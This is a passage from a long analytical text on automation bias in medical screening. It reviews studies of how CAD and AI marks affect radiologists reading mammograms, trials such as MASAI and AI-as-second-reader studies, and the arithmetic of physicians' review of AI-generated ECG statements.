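Taplin's team (2006), whose work Alberdi and colleagues summarize in their chapter, avoided the problem of mismatched groups by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without CAD. According to Patient Care, which was apparently reporting on the same experiment, the radiologists identified 37.4 percent of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1 percent with it. For marked cancers, the figures were 82.7 and 83.1 percent. Detection of unmarked cancers fell with CAD, as in the British experiment, but by much less.

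Newer software has not removed the effect. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent. This set was also artificial, with cancer in 40 of the 60 cases.

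When readers saw the AI's false marks on 14 healthy women, however, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women. Six of the ten readers marked something on her mammogram for recall when they read it unaided, but only two did so after seeing three AI marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A low score may reassure a reader who was already worried about the same spot.

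### A trial with no average effect

The earlier trial, which Taylor and colleagues published in 2004, had seemed to show that CAD made no difference. Fifty British readers each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the ImageChecker's marks and once without. The order was random, and at least a week separated the two readings. Neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly.

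An average change of zero in sensitivity can hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose ten readers each read 20 mammograms with cancer, and without CAD they find the cancer in 140 of the 200 readings. With CAD, the eight ordinary readers each find one more easy cancer, but the two best readers each miss four difficult cancers they would have found alone. The total is still 140, so sensitivity stays at 70 percent. With the software, sensitivity would rise five percentage points at a clinic staffed only by ordinary readers and fall 20 points at one staffed only by the best.

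Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the trial to look for such a pattern. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They scored each reader's discriminating ability, also without CAD, as

sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A reader who recalls 80 percent of women with cancer and 20 percent of healthy women has a specificity of 80 percent and scores 0.80 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The readers in the trial scored from 0.37 to 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then used a regression model to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the marks. The difference is the estimated effect of CAD for that combination of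 ability and difficulty.

CAD helped the weaker readers with easy cancers but hindered the strongest readers with difficult ones. With the marks, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (uncertainty range 0.3 to 2.8), or roughly 32 more recalls in 1,980 decisions. The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (range 3.4 to 25.7), or roughly 13 fewer in 90 decisions.

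The result for the best readers is fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after seeing where the effects appeared, which tends to exaggerate differences. Luck may also explain the result, because people chosen for a high score on one test tend to score lower on the next, with or without a computer. Unaided, the six best readers recalled 40 percent of the difficult cancers, compared with 29 percent for the other readers. If that advantage had been pure luck, it would have disappeared on a second reading, accounting for 11 of the 14.5 points.

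Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck explains much, because readers' discriminating ability had no statistically significant relation to their sensitivity. That is a reasonable reply, but six readers are too few to settle the question. Having some of them read the mammograms twice without CAD would have shown how far the best scores fall when CAD plays no part.

A firmer finding is that the CAD software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Readers therefore got the most help with cancers that nearly all of them would have found anyway. Alberdi and colleagues argue that designers should tune CAD to the cancers readers tend to miss, even if its overall sensitivity does not improve.

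### Why a missing mark sways a reader

Readers who trust the software may search less thoroughly. Taib's team tracked readers' eyes and found that they paused on the image slightly less often when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44 fixations per second) than when they read unaided (0.47). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's view that this reduced search effort left cancers undetected. Reduced effort may have contributed, but a 6 percent drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half.

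A reader may also see the cancer and dismiss it. Alberdi's group looked for this in 5,839 reports from the British trial, in which readers had marked each spot that worried them. With CAD, readers were less likely to detect a cancer that the software had not marked or to judge it malignant, and more likely to judge a cancer malignant if the software had marked it. They were using the software's marks to help decide what a spot was, although the designers meant the marks only to draw attention to it. False marks also made readers more likely to mistake harmless spots for cancer, which can lead to errors of commission.

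In about 13.5 percent of the recalls of women with cancer, the reports showed that the reader had marked a harmless spot instead of the cancer. Most studies record only whether the woman was recalled, so they count these recalls as correct.

A third possibility is that readers make their first decision differently because they know the marks are coming. A reader who would recall a doubtful case when working alone may pass it at first, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. When no mark appears, she leaves her decision unchanged. She can then miss a cancer because of CAD without breaking the rule against dropping a finding because CAD did not mark it. If this happens, the manufacturer's instructions cannot prevent it. The ImageChecker's labeling stated that using it as directed would not increase the potential for missed lesions, but Povyakalo and colleagues think their results appear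 to contradict this claim.

Relying on a missing mark is not wholly irrational. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, and the software leaves no marks at all on 10 percent of those with cancer and 20 percent of the others. The chance of cancer among women without marks is

5 / (5 + 1,990) = 0.25 percent,

and among women with at least one mark it is

45 / (45 + 7,960) = 0.56 percent.

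The chance that a woman has cancer is 0.5 percent before anyone looks at the marks. A mark barely raises that chance, but the absence of marks halves it, so readers are right to find the absence more informative. They are wrong if they let it outweigh what they can see. If a faint mass has a 10 percent chance of being cancer and the missing mark halves the odds, the chance is still about 5 percent. Roughly the same share of recalled women had cancer in Freer and Ulissey's study, so the woman should still be recalled.

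### Wrong suggestions, with and without an explanation

Besides marking suspicious spots, newer systems can suggest how suspicious the whole mammogram is, using the categories of BI-RADS, the standard American reporting scale. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on such suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

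Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 percent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that his team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists in particular. The comparison overstates automation bias because it compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion.

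Experience also helped in an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulging arteries. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false AI marks cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 percent. The share stayed at 63.3 percent for very experienced readers.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Povyakalo and colleagues that CAD harmed the best readers most, but the errors are different. A skilled reader can recognize a false mark or a wrong category as implausible. A missing mark can make a reader miss a cancer only if she would have found it without CAD, and a weak reader would have found few of the difficult ones. According to Alberdi and colleagues, studies of spelling and grammar checkers similarly found that errors the program failed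 to flag harmed skilled writers more than unskilled ones.

Software designers hope that explanations will help readers recognize bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 test of this idea led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them malignant, in three phases at least a month apart. They read first without help, then with AI suggestions, and finally with both suggestions and heatmaps, which are colored overlays showing the areas that most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

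When the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before reading the mammogram, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 percent). Heatmaps reduced this to 32 of 180 (17.8 percent). Reading the mammogram first gave little protection here, since the wrong suggestion still led them into error in 33.9 percent of readings without heatmaps and 17.2 percent with them. On mammograms with unaltered suggestions, the radiologists were right 86.2 percent of the time unaided. If they were about as accurate on mammograms with altered suggestions, mistakes they would have made anyway explain well under half of the 36.1 percent.

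The benefit of heatmaps is less certain than it appears from those numbers. The heatmap phase came last, so the radiologists were reading each mammogram for the third time. The errors were also artificial. If the researchers changed the category but not the heatmap, the two might have visibly disagreed, whereas a real AI error would usually come with a matching heatmap. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment outside mammography in which clinicians given systematically biased AI predictions were 61.7 percent accurate without explanations and 63.9 percent accurate with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

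### From a CAD result to a probability

To weigh a CAD result properly, a reader needs some idea of how likely cancer is given that result. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) tested this ability in 28 radiologists at two annual radiology conferences. They estimated the chance that each imaginary patient had cancer from four facts: how common cancer was, how often the software flagged cancers, how often it flagged healthy women, and whether it had flagged this patient. They saw no mammograms.

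In one version of the task, five women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software flags all of them along with half of the healthy women. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer is

5 / (5 + 497.5) = 1 percent.

Across all versions, the radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by an average of 30 percentage points. They overestimated it even when the software flagged every cancer and had not flagged the woman, so the correct answer was zero. The prevalence of cancer had no significant effect on their answers, although they were shown it each time.

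Only three of the 28 radiologists specialized in mammography, and none of the 28 decided whom to recall. The experiment tested recall decisions on 25 laypeople, mostly in their twenties. These laypeople overestimated by 37 points on average, and recalled 83 percent of the women the software had flagged and 38 percent of those it had not. The experiment does not show that radiologists would recall women at such rates. In practice radiologists dismiss nearly all CAD marks, which suggests they do not think a mark means a high chance of cancer.

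Overestimating the risk of cancer could help explain the extra recalls in the early years of CAD. It cannot explain missed cancers, because a radiologist who overestimates the risk after a negative result should be less likely to dismiss a suspicious spot. Radiologists probably do not calculate this risk at all when they read an image.

### Weak software or biased use

Pesapane's team suggests that biased reading may have been an underrecognized cause of CAD's failure, which most accounts blame on the software. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane goes further, saying that CAD "did not fail in isolation" and that the profession also evaluated and deployed it badly and read badly alongside it.

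The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. The change in sensitivity with CAD is

(share of cancers marked × gain on marked cancers) − (share unmarked × loss on unmarked cancers).

In the British trial the software marked 45 of the 60 cancers, or 75 percent. With Patient Care's figures, the gain on marked cancers is 0.4 points and the loss on unmarked ones is 7.3 points, so the change is

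(0.75 × 0.4) − (0.25 × 7.3) = −1.5 points.

Without the loss on unmarked cancers, CAD would have produced a gain of just 0.3 points. On these figures, bias can explain why CAD did slight harm, but not why it lacked the large benefit its makers expected. That benefit had to come from marked cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, but they missed about 17 in every 100 marked cancers whether or not they used CAD.

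Whether to blame the software or the radiologists for those 17 is partly a matter of definition. The software marked the right places and the radiologists dismissed the marks, but useful marks are so rare that radiologists develop a sensible habit of dismissing marks. Poor software can also cause the bias. Zheng's team had seven radiologists read the same images with marks of varying quality, and Alberdi and colleagues report that the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were worse.

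Results with newer software support the same conclusion. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Good software evidently does not remove the bias, since Taib's readers were still badly misled when a modern system missed a cancer. But it leaves fewer cancers unmarked, so the bias can do harm less often. Weak software is therefore the better explanation of why CAD brought no benefit, though biased use probably made the result somewhat worse. Lehman and colleagues found a drop in sensitivity among radiologists who read both with and without CAD, which would fit this added loss.

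A trial in ordinary screening could test whether bias matters or weak software is the only problem. The software would analyze every mammogram but show its marks on only half of them, chosen at random. If bias matters, radiologists should find fewer of the unmarked cancers when marks are shown. If weak software is the only problem, showing marks should not change the share of unmarked cancers they find and should only slightly raise the share of marked ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 37 to 30 percent in the share of unmarked cancers found, the trial would need about 650 unmarked cancers in each half. With five cancers per 1,000 women and a quarter of them unmarked, that means about 520,000 women in each half.

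A cheaper study could use stored mammograms. Researchers could run the old CAD program on images that clinics took before and after adopting it, and identify the cancers it leaves unmarked. If radiologists missed more of those cancers after adoption, but no more of the marked ones, biased use would be the likely cause.

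## Ways of combining reader and machine

A hospital can do little about errors in the software it buys, but it can choose how readers use the software. It can show readers the machine's answer immediately or only after they have recorded their own, and it can warn them that the machine makes mistakes. It can also use the machine as a separate second reader and have people settle disagreements, or use the machine to sort cases by risk and decide how many people read each one. Some researchers would leave certain cases to the machine alone. The evidence on these choices is uneven. The participants in the best-known experiments on reading order and warnings had never been trained to read a mammogram, whereas a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women tested sorting by risk.

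### Searching before the marks appear

The FDA requires radiologists to read a mammogram before seeing the CAD marks, but a reader who expects help may search less carefully. In a 2019 eye-tracking study, Du-Crow's team found that people looked at less of an image when CAD marks were going to follow than when they worked without CAD.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared searching a mammogram before seeing the CAD marks with seeing the marks from the start. The experiment took place at the University of Warwick with 20 participants, who were about 19 years old on average and had no training in reading mammograms. Radiologists rarely have time for such experiments, which need thousands of images for cancers to be rare. Kunar pasted pictures of four cancers onto normal mammograms and taught the participants to recognize them.

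Each participant then judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, 100 of which contained a cancer in each session. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 and the wrong place in 20. The other 20 had no box. A quarter of the mammograms without cancer also had a box. In one session, the box appeared with the mammogram. In the other, participants searched and answered first, then saw the box and answered again.

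Participants missed 29 percent of the cancers when the box appeared immediately and 21 percent when they searched before seeing it, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. For cancers with no box, any difference could have been due to chance. This is disappointing because radiologists in the earlier experiments did badly on cancers the software had left unmarked.

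Even the improvement with misplaced boxes may be partly an illusion. Participants reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. They took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and 0.5 seconds over the second, so they hardly searched again. Kunar thinks they probably took the box as a sign that they had missed something. A participant who changed her answer to "present" because of a misplaced box would get credit for a cancer she had not seen. However, false boxes on healthy mammograms caused no more false alarms when they appeared after the first answer than when they appeared at once, which counts against this explanation.

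Searching first also had a cost. Participants missed 11 percent of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6 percent when the box appeared at once, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. The better order therefore depends on how often the software is right. If the overall miss rates count every cancer equally, participants who saw the box at once missed about 64 percent of the cancers without a correct box, and those who searched first missed 36 percent. Suppose better software marked 90 of 100 cancers correctly and these error rates stayed the same. With the box shown at once, readers would miss

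(90 × 0.06) + (10 × 0.64) = 11.8 cancers,

and if they searched first they would miss

(90 × 0.11) + (10 × 0.36) = 13.5 cancers.

Readers who follow the order that the FDA requires would then find slightly fewer cancers. Error rates from untrained people cannot predict how well radiologists would perform, but the calculation shows that a rule designed for weak software may not suit strong software. Radiologists may also gain less from searching first than Kunar's participants did. In Pesapane's experiment, wrong suggestions misled radiologists almost as often when they had read the mammogram first as when they had not.

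### Marks on request

A compromise is to let readers choose whether to see the machine's marks. In another of Kunar's experiments, also with 20 untrained participants, people answered first and could then ask to see the marks. They did so for only 34 percent of the mammograms, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They missed 32 percent of the cancers, compared with 26 percent when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was much lower, at 17 percent rather than 30 percent.

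Kunar excluded about 14 percent of the responses because they came within a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to have examined the image. Radiologists would be more careful than these participants. In a 2013 study by Hupse's team, readers found masses more effectively when they could ask for the CAD marks than when the marks appeared automatically, although cancers were far more common in that test than in screening.

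Marks shown on request help only if readers ask for them when they are about to make a mistake, and the doctors in Novotny's ECG experiment were bad at telling when they were about to make one.

### Warning readers about the software

Warning readers that CAD can be wrong takes almost no effort. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested such warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in reading mammograms. In each experiment, half the participants read a message about the benefits of CAD and the other half read a warning. The software correctly marked 60 percent of the masses or cancers in all three experiments.

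Participants first received a mild warning that the marks were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly, and it had no detectable effect.

The second, much stronger warning said that people rely on the marks and fail to search properly, that the marks are often incorrect, and that participants should ignore them. Participants who read it missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms on marked healthy mammograms, than those who had read about the benefits. They missed no more of the correctly marked cancers, so they evidently did not ignore the marks completely.

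Half of the mammograms in that experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson repeated the experiment with cancer in only 10 percent, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. Cancers are about 20 times rarer than that in real screening. A warning might therefore spare some healthy women a recall, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent missed cancers.

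The comparison may also overstate the warning's effect, because the other group in the two later experiments was explicitly told to use the marks, and that encouragement could account for some of the difference. A third group with neutral instructions would have separated the two effects. A clinic that pays for CAD is unlikely to tell its radiologists to ignore it. Kunar and Watson also recommend training that shows readers the kinds of cases in which the software fails, which seems more practical.

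### The machine as a second reader

In European-style double reading, software can replace one of the two readers. The remaining reader can then work without seeing the software's output, so its wrong and missing marks cannot influence her. Other readers arbitrate when her reading differs from the software's, but they see its output and can make a mistake by following or rejecting it.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this arrangement on stored mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centers. The main comparison covers 45,602 of them. Nearly all the others were women whose mammograms the software could not handle, for example because they had breast implants. Google made the software and employed several of the researchers.

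In the human arm, the researchers used two readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the software's. One center sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other arbitrates every proposed recall. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under these rules. They examined the mammograms, including any from the previous screening round, before they saw the earlier opinions and the boxes the software had drawn.

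The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. Many of these cancers would have been invisible or very faint on the original mammogram, so overall sensitivity was only about 50 percent. In the table, "before arbitration" means that at least one reader, human or machine, would have recalled the woman.

| Group | Women | Human arm, before and after arbitration | AI arm, before and after arbitration |
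|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled: cancer found at the original screen | 352 | 100% and 92.6% | 99.1% and 92.3% |
| Recalled: interval cancer | 136 | 15.4% and 5.9% | 32.4% and 8.8% |
| Recalled: cancer found at the next screen | 235 | 12.8% and 5.5% | 34.0% and 8.1% |
| Recalled: all cancers | 723 | 55.7% and 48.0% | 65.4% and 49.2% |
| Cleared: women without cancer | 44,879 | 91.3% and 96.5% | 88.2% and 96.8% |

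The final results in the two arms were almost the same, and the AI arm met the researchers' target of being no more than five percentage points worse in sensitivity or specificity. But before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about a third of the women whose cancers were found later, more than twice the share in the human arm. Arbitration overturned most of those recalls. If they had stood, some women might have been treated years earlier.

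The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screen. The paper's detection rates imply that the AI had flagged about 437 women with cancer, so the arbiters wrongly overruled it in about 21 percent of them. The share was about 4 percent for cancers found at the original screen and 76 percent for those found later.

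The arbiters rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, a correction rate of 74 percent. They overruled about 25 incorrect AI decisions for every correct one. The studies of false atrial fibrillation statements gave only a correction rate.

Not all 93 overruled recalls should count as human mistakes. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women. For 36 of these, the AI had boxed only the wrong places, so an arbiter who saw nothing suspicious in the boxes had judged them correctly. The clearest mistakes are the 24 women for whom the AI boxed only the cancer. For another 20, it boxed the cancer and at least one harmless spot, which may have made the arbiters doubt its other boxes.

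The arbiters also had earlier mammograms for 75 percent of the 93 women, which the AI did not analyze. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is less worrying. The AI gave no reasons or scores, so the arbiters could not tell which boxes were borderline. Warren and colleagues suggest that showing the AI's confidence, analyzing earlier images and drawing fewer false boxes would help arbiters recognize its correct recalls. Before the study, the readers had practiced on 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the right answer, so basic training alone evidently did not solve the problem.

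Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 53 percent, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142 percent at the center that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI arm took 40 percent less reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On that assumption, their published counts give a smaller saving:

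1 − (45,602 + 5 × 5,283) / (91,204 + 5 × 3,449) = 34 percent.

Either saving would be large for a country short of radiologists, but mammograms the software could not process would still need two human readers.

Because the mammograms were old, no woman's care depended on the arbiters' decisions. The arbiters also knew which opinions came from the AI, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. They might trust it more, or less, after working with it for a year.

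A screening program could instead keep both human readers and add the machine as a third. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study of this kind, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the machine from influencing either human reading and gives each woman another chance to have a cancer detected, but it cannot relieve a shortage of radiologists.

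### Sorting mammograms by risk

A machine can also save work by selecting the mammograms that need two readers. The main evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial led by Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

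The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. They excluded 19 from the analysis, leaving 53,043 women in the AI arm and 52,872 in the standard arm, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard arm. In the AI arm, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, much as CAD had done.

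About 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI arm went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 women, radiologists therefore made about

(90 × 1) + (10 × 2) = 110 readings

instead of 200, a reduction of 45 percent. The trial reported 44 percent.

The researchers then followed the women for two years to count the interval cancers.

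| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" with AI. The figure matches the counts, 82 with AI and 93 without, but the trial did not establish that AI caused a reduction. A difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

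MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20 percent, so the researchers needed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.20 times the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed. But the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about a third to an increase of almost a fifth. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a European expert panel, also describes the 12 percent reduction as nonsignificant.

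The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), although it is easy to misread. The trial counted a cancer as missed only if it surfaced within two years. In the AI arm, sensitivity was therefore

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 percent.

If the AI arm had matched the standard arm's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 percent. About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from the uncertain drop in interval cancers.

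AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have surfaced after the two years, or never. Finding cancers that would never have surfaced does not help women, but the expert panel believes the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which are more often harmless, and this supports the panel's view. The next screening round would provide stronger evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the women from the AI arm if the AI had found cancers earlier.

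MASAI compared two whole workflows that differed in several ways at once. In the AI arm, the program sorted the mammograms, most women had one reader instead of two, and the readers saw marks. The trial therefore cannot show whether the marks helped or whether sorting alone would have done as well. It also cannot show how much the radiologists added to the program, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both arms. Measuring that would have required a third arm in which the program decided alone.

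Studies without random assignment also favor AI-supported reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national program, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and the reading workload fell by a third. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. These results are more encouraging than anything CAD achieved in ordinary practice. As in the CAD studies, though, the groups compared may also have differed in other ways.

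### Leaving some mammograms to the machine

Radiologists could save even more time if nobody read the low-risk mammograms, but some cancers would be missed. In the comparison of software versions, the older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. If a program that finds 60 cancers among 10,000 women let the machine clear everyone who scored 9 or less, it would miss about eight of those cancers with the older version and four with the newer one. Clearing only the lowest scores would miss fewer cancers but leave radiologists more mammograms to read.

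The newer version did no better with interval cancers. It gave 44.5 percent of them a score of 10, compared with 45.0 percent for the older version. Software improvements on cancers that radiologists already find may not extend to the ones they miss.

Warren and colleagues mention the opposite possibility of recalling a woman without arbitration if the AI is very confident that she has cancer. A mistake would be less serious here, because the doctors who do the follow-up tests can correct the machine's error. A woman who is wrongly cleared may not be checked again until her next screen.

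Direct recall would probably do more to save the arbiters' time than to catch missed cancers. The arbiters rejected very few of the AI's correct recalls when the cancer was visible enough for the original readers to find, and those are presumably the cases in which the AI is most confident. They mostly rejected recalls for cancers that surfaced later, where the AI often boxed the wrong place. Recalling every woman the AI flagged, without any human check, would produce many more false alarms. In the British study, the AI flagged 7.0 percent of the women without cancer, more than twice the 3.2 percent who would have been recalled after arbitration.

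Comparisons of AI with human readers can make machine-only reading look safer than it is. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports a review of 16 studies. In specially arranged reading tests, AI had an 87 percent chance of ranking a woman with cancer above one without it, compared with 81 percent for human readers. But when researchers compared AI with readings from real screening, it performed about as well as people. A program that replaced two readers and arbitration with AI alone would also lose more than one person's judgment.

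### Removing the technician from long ECG recordings

Machine-only reading is closer to what happens in practice with portable ECG monitors, which patients wear for days or weeks. No physician looks at every heartbeat in such a recording. A technician usually uses software to go through it and select episodes for a report, which the physician then reviews.

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether an AI program, DeepRhythmAI, could do the technician's part. They ran it on recordings from 14,606 American patients, who wore a monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. Technicians had already read the same recordings as part of their routine work. The researchers selected 5,235 short strips on which the program, a technician or both had reported a particular rhythm.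 Panels of cardiologists then judged the strips without knowing how they had been selected.

The main measure was how many patients had a critical arrhythmia that the reader missed throughout the recording. Critical arrhythmias included atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds, long pauses in the heartbeat and sustained ventricular tachycardia. The program missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients and the technicians in 44.3, about 14 times as many. The paper's other figure, "17 times", comes from a secondary analysis that leaves out cases in which the reader noticed a critical arrhythmia but named the wrong one, since the physician would still have seen the episode.

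The program raised more false alarms than the technicians, about 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 5. For 1,000 patients recorded for 14 days each, a physician would have about 98 more false alarms to reject, but 41 fewer patients would have a critical arrhythmia missed. That seems a good tradeoff if physicians reject the false alarms reliably.

In the study, only 27 percent of the program's reports of sustained ventricular tachycardia were correct, compared with 68 percent of the technicians'. For atrial fibrillation, the figures were 82 and 89 percent. The study did not test whether false alarms would lead to treatment, but some probably would, because physicians in the studies of ordinary ECGs left between 6 and 47 percent of false atrial fibrillation statements uncorrected.

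Without the technician, the physician can reject a false alarm, because the program shows her the episode, but she cannot correct a missed arrhythmia, because she never receives that part of the recording. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on the program's miss rate, which the researchers could not measure completely. They counted an arrhythmia as missed by one reader only if the other had found it, so the results leave out any that both missed.

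The technicians also used older software, so the study compared the new program with people using an old one. Technicians who used the new program might have missed just as few arrhythmias and raised fewer false alarms. Some of the researchers worked for Medicalgorithmics, which makes both DeepRhythmAI and the monitor.

*Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a British screening trial in which an algorithm analyzed each recording and technicians at the monitoring company iRhythm reviewed its findings. The researchers in Oxford accepted the company's report without overreading it and required no further test to confirm a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, though the patient's own doctor could order one.

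## How to calculate what the confirmation adds

A physician who reviews machine statements removes some errors and introduces others. The studies of false atrial fibrillation counted only the errors physicians removed. Whether the review helps overall also depends on how many correct statements physicians change to incorrect ones and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Three rates and a break-even point

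Let e be the machine's error rate, the share of its statements that are wrong. Let c be the correction rate and h the wrongful override rate. The physician leaves a share 1 − c of the wrong statements uncorrected and makes a share h of the right ones wrong. After her review, the share of statements that are wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h.

Before the review it was e, so the review reduces errors by

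ec − (1 − e)h.

The review helps only if ec is larger than (1 − e)h, so the break-even value of h is ec / (1 − e). A physician who overrides correct statements more often than that introduces more errors than they correct.

In Swedish primary care, 9.0 percent of the atrial fibrillation and flutter statements were wrong, and doctors corrected 53 percent of those. Of 1,000 statements, 90 would be wrong, and doctors would correct 48 and leave 42. The other 910 would be right. If doctors changed 48 of those to something wrong, they would cancel out all their corrections, so the break-even rate is

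48 / 910 = 5.3 percent.

The table adds the American hospital data, in which 19.2 percent of the statements were wrong.

| Who checked 1,000 statements | Wrong before review | Corrected | Left wrong | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish primary care doctors | 90 | 48 | 42 | 5.3% |
| American overreading cardiologists | 192 | 138 | 54 | 17% |
| American cardiologists treating the patient | 192 | 180 | 12 | 22% |

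The overreading cardiologists corrected a larger share of the errors than the Swedish doctors did, but more errors remained because the cardiologists' program made twice as many. With more errors to correct, the cardiologists could also wrongly override more correct readings before they introduced more errors than they removed.

None of these studies reported h, because the researchers looked up only the patients whose statement was wrong. Starting from positive statements also leaves out patients whose condition the program missed, and there could be many. When Kraik and colleagues reread whole ECGs, they found missed abnormalities about as often as false ones.

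### An English study with all three rates

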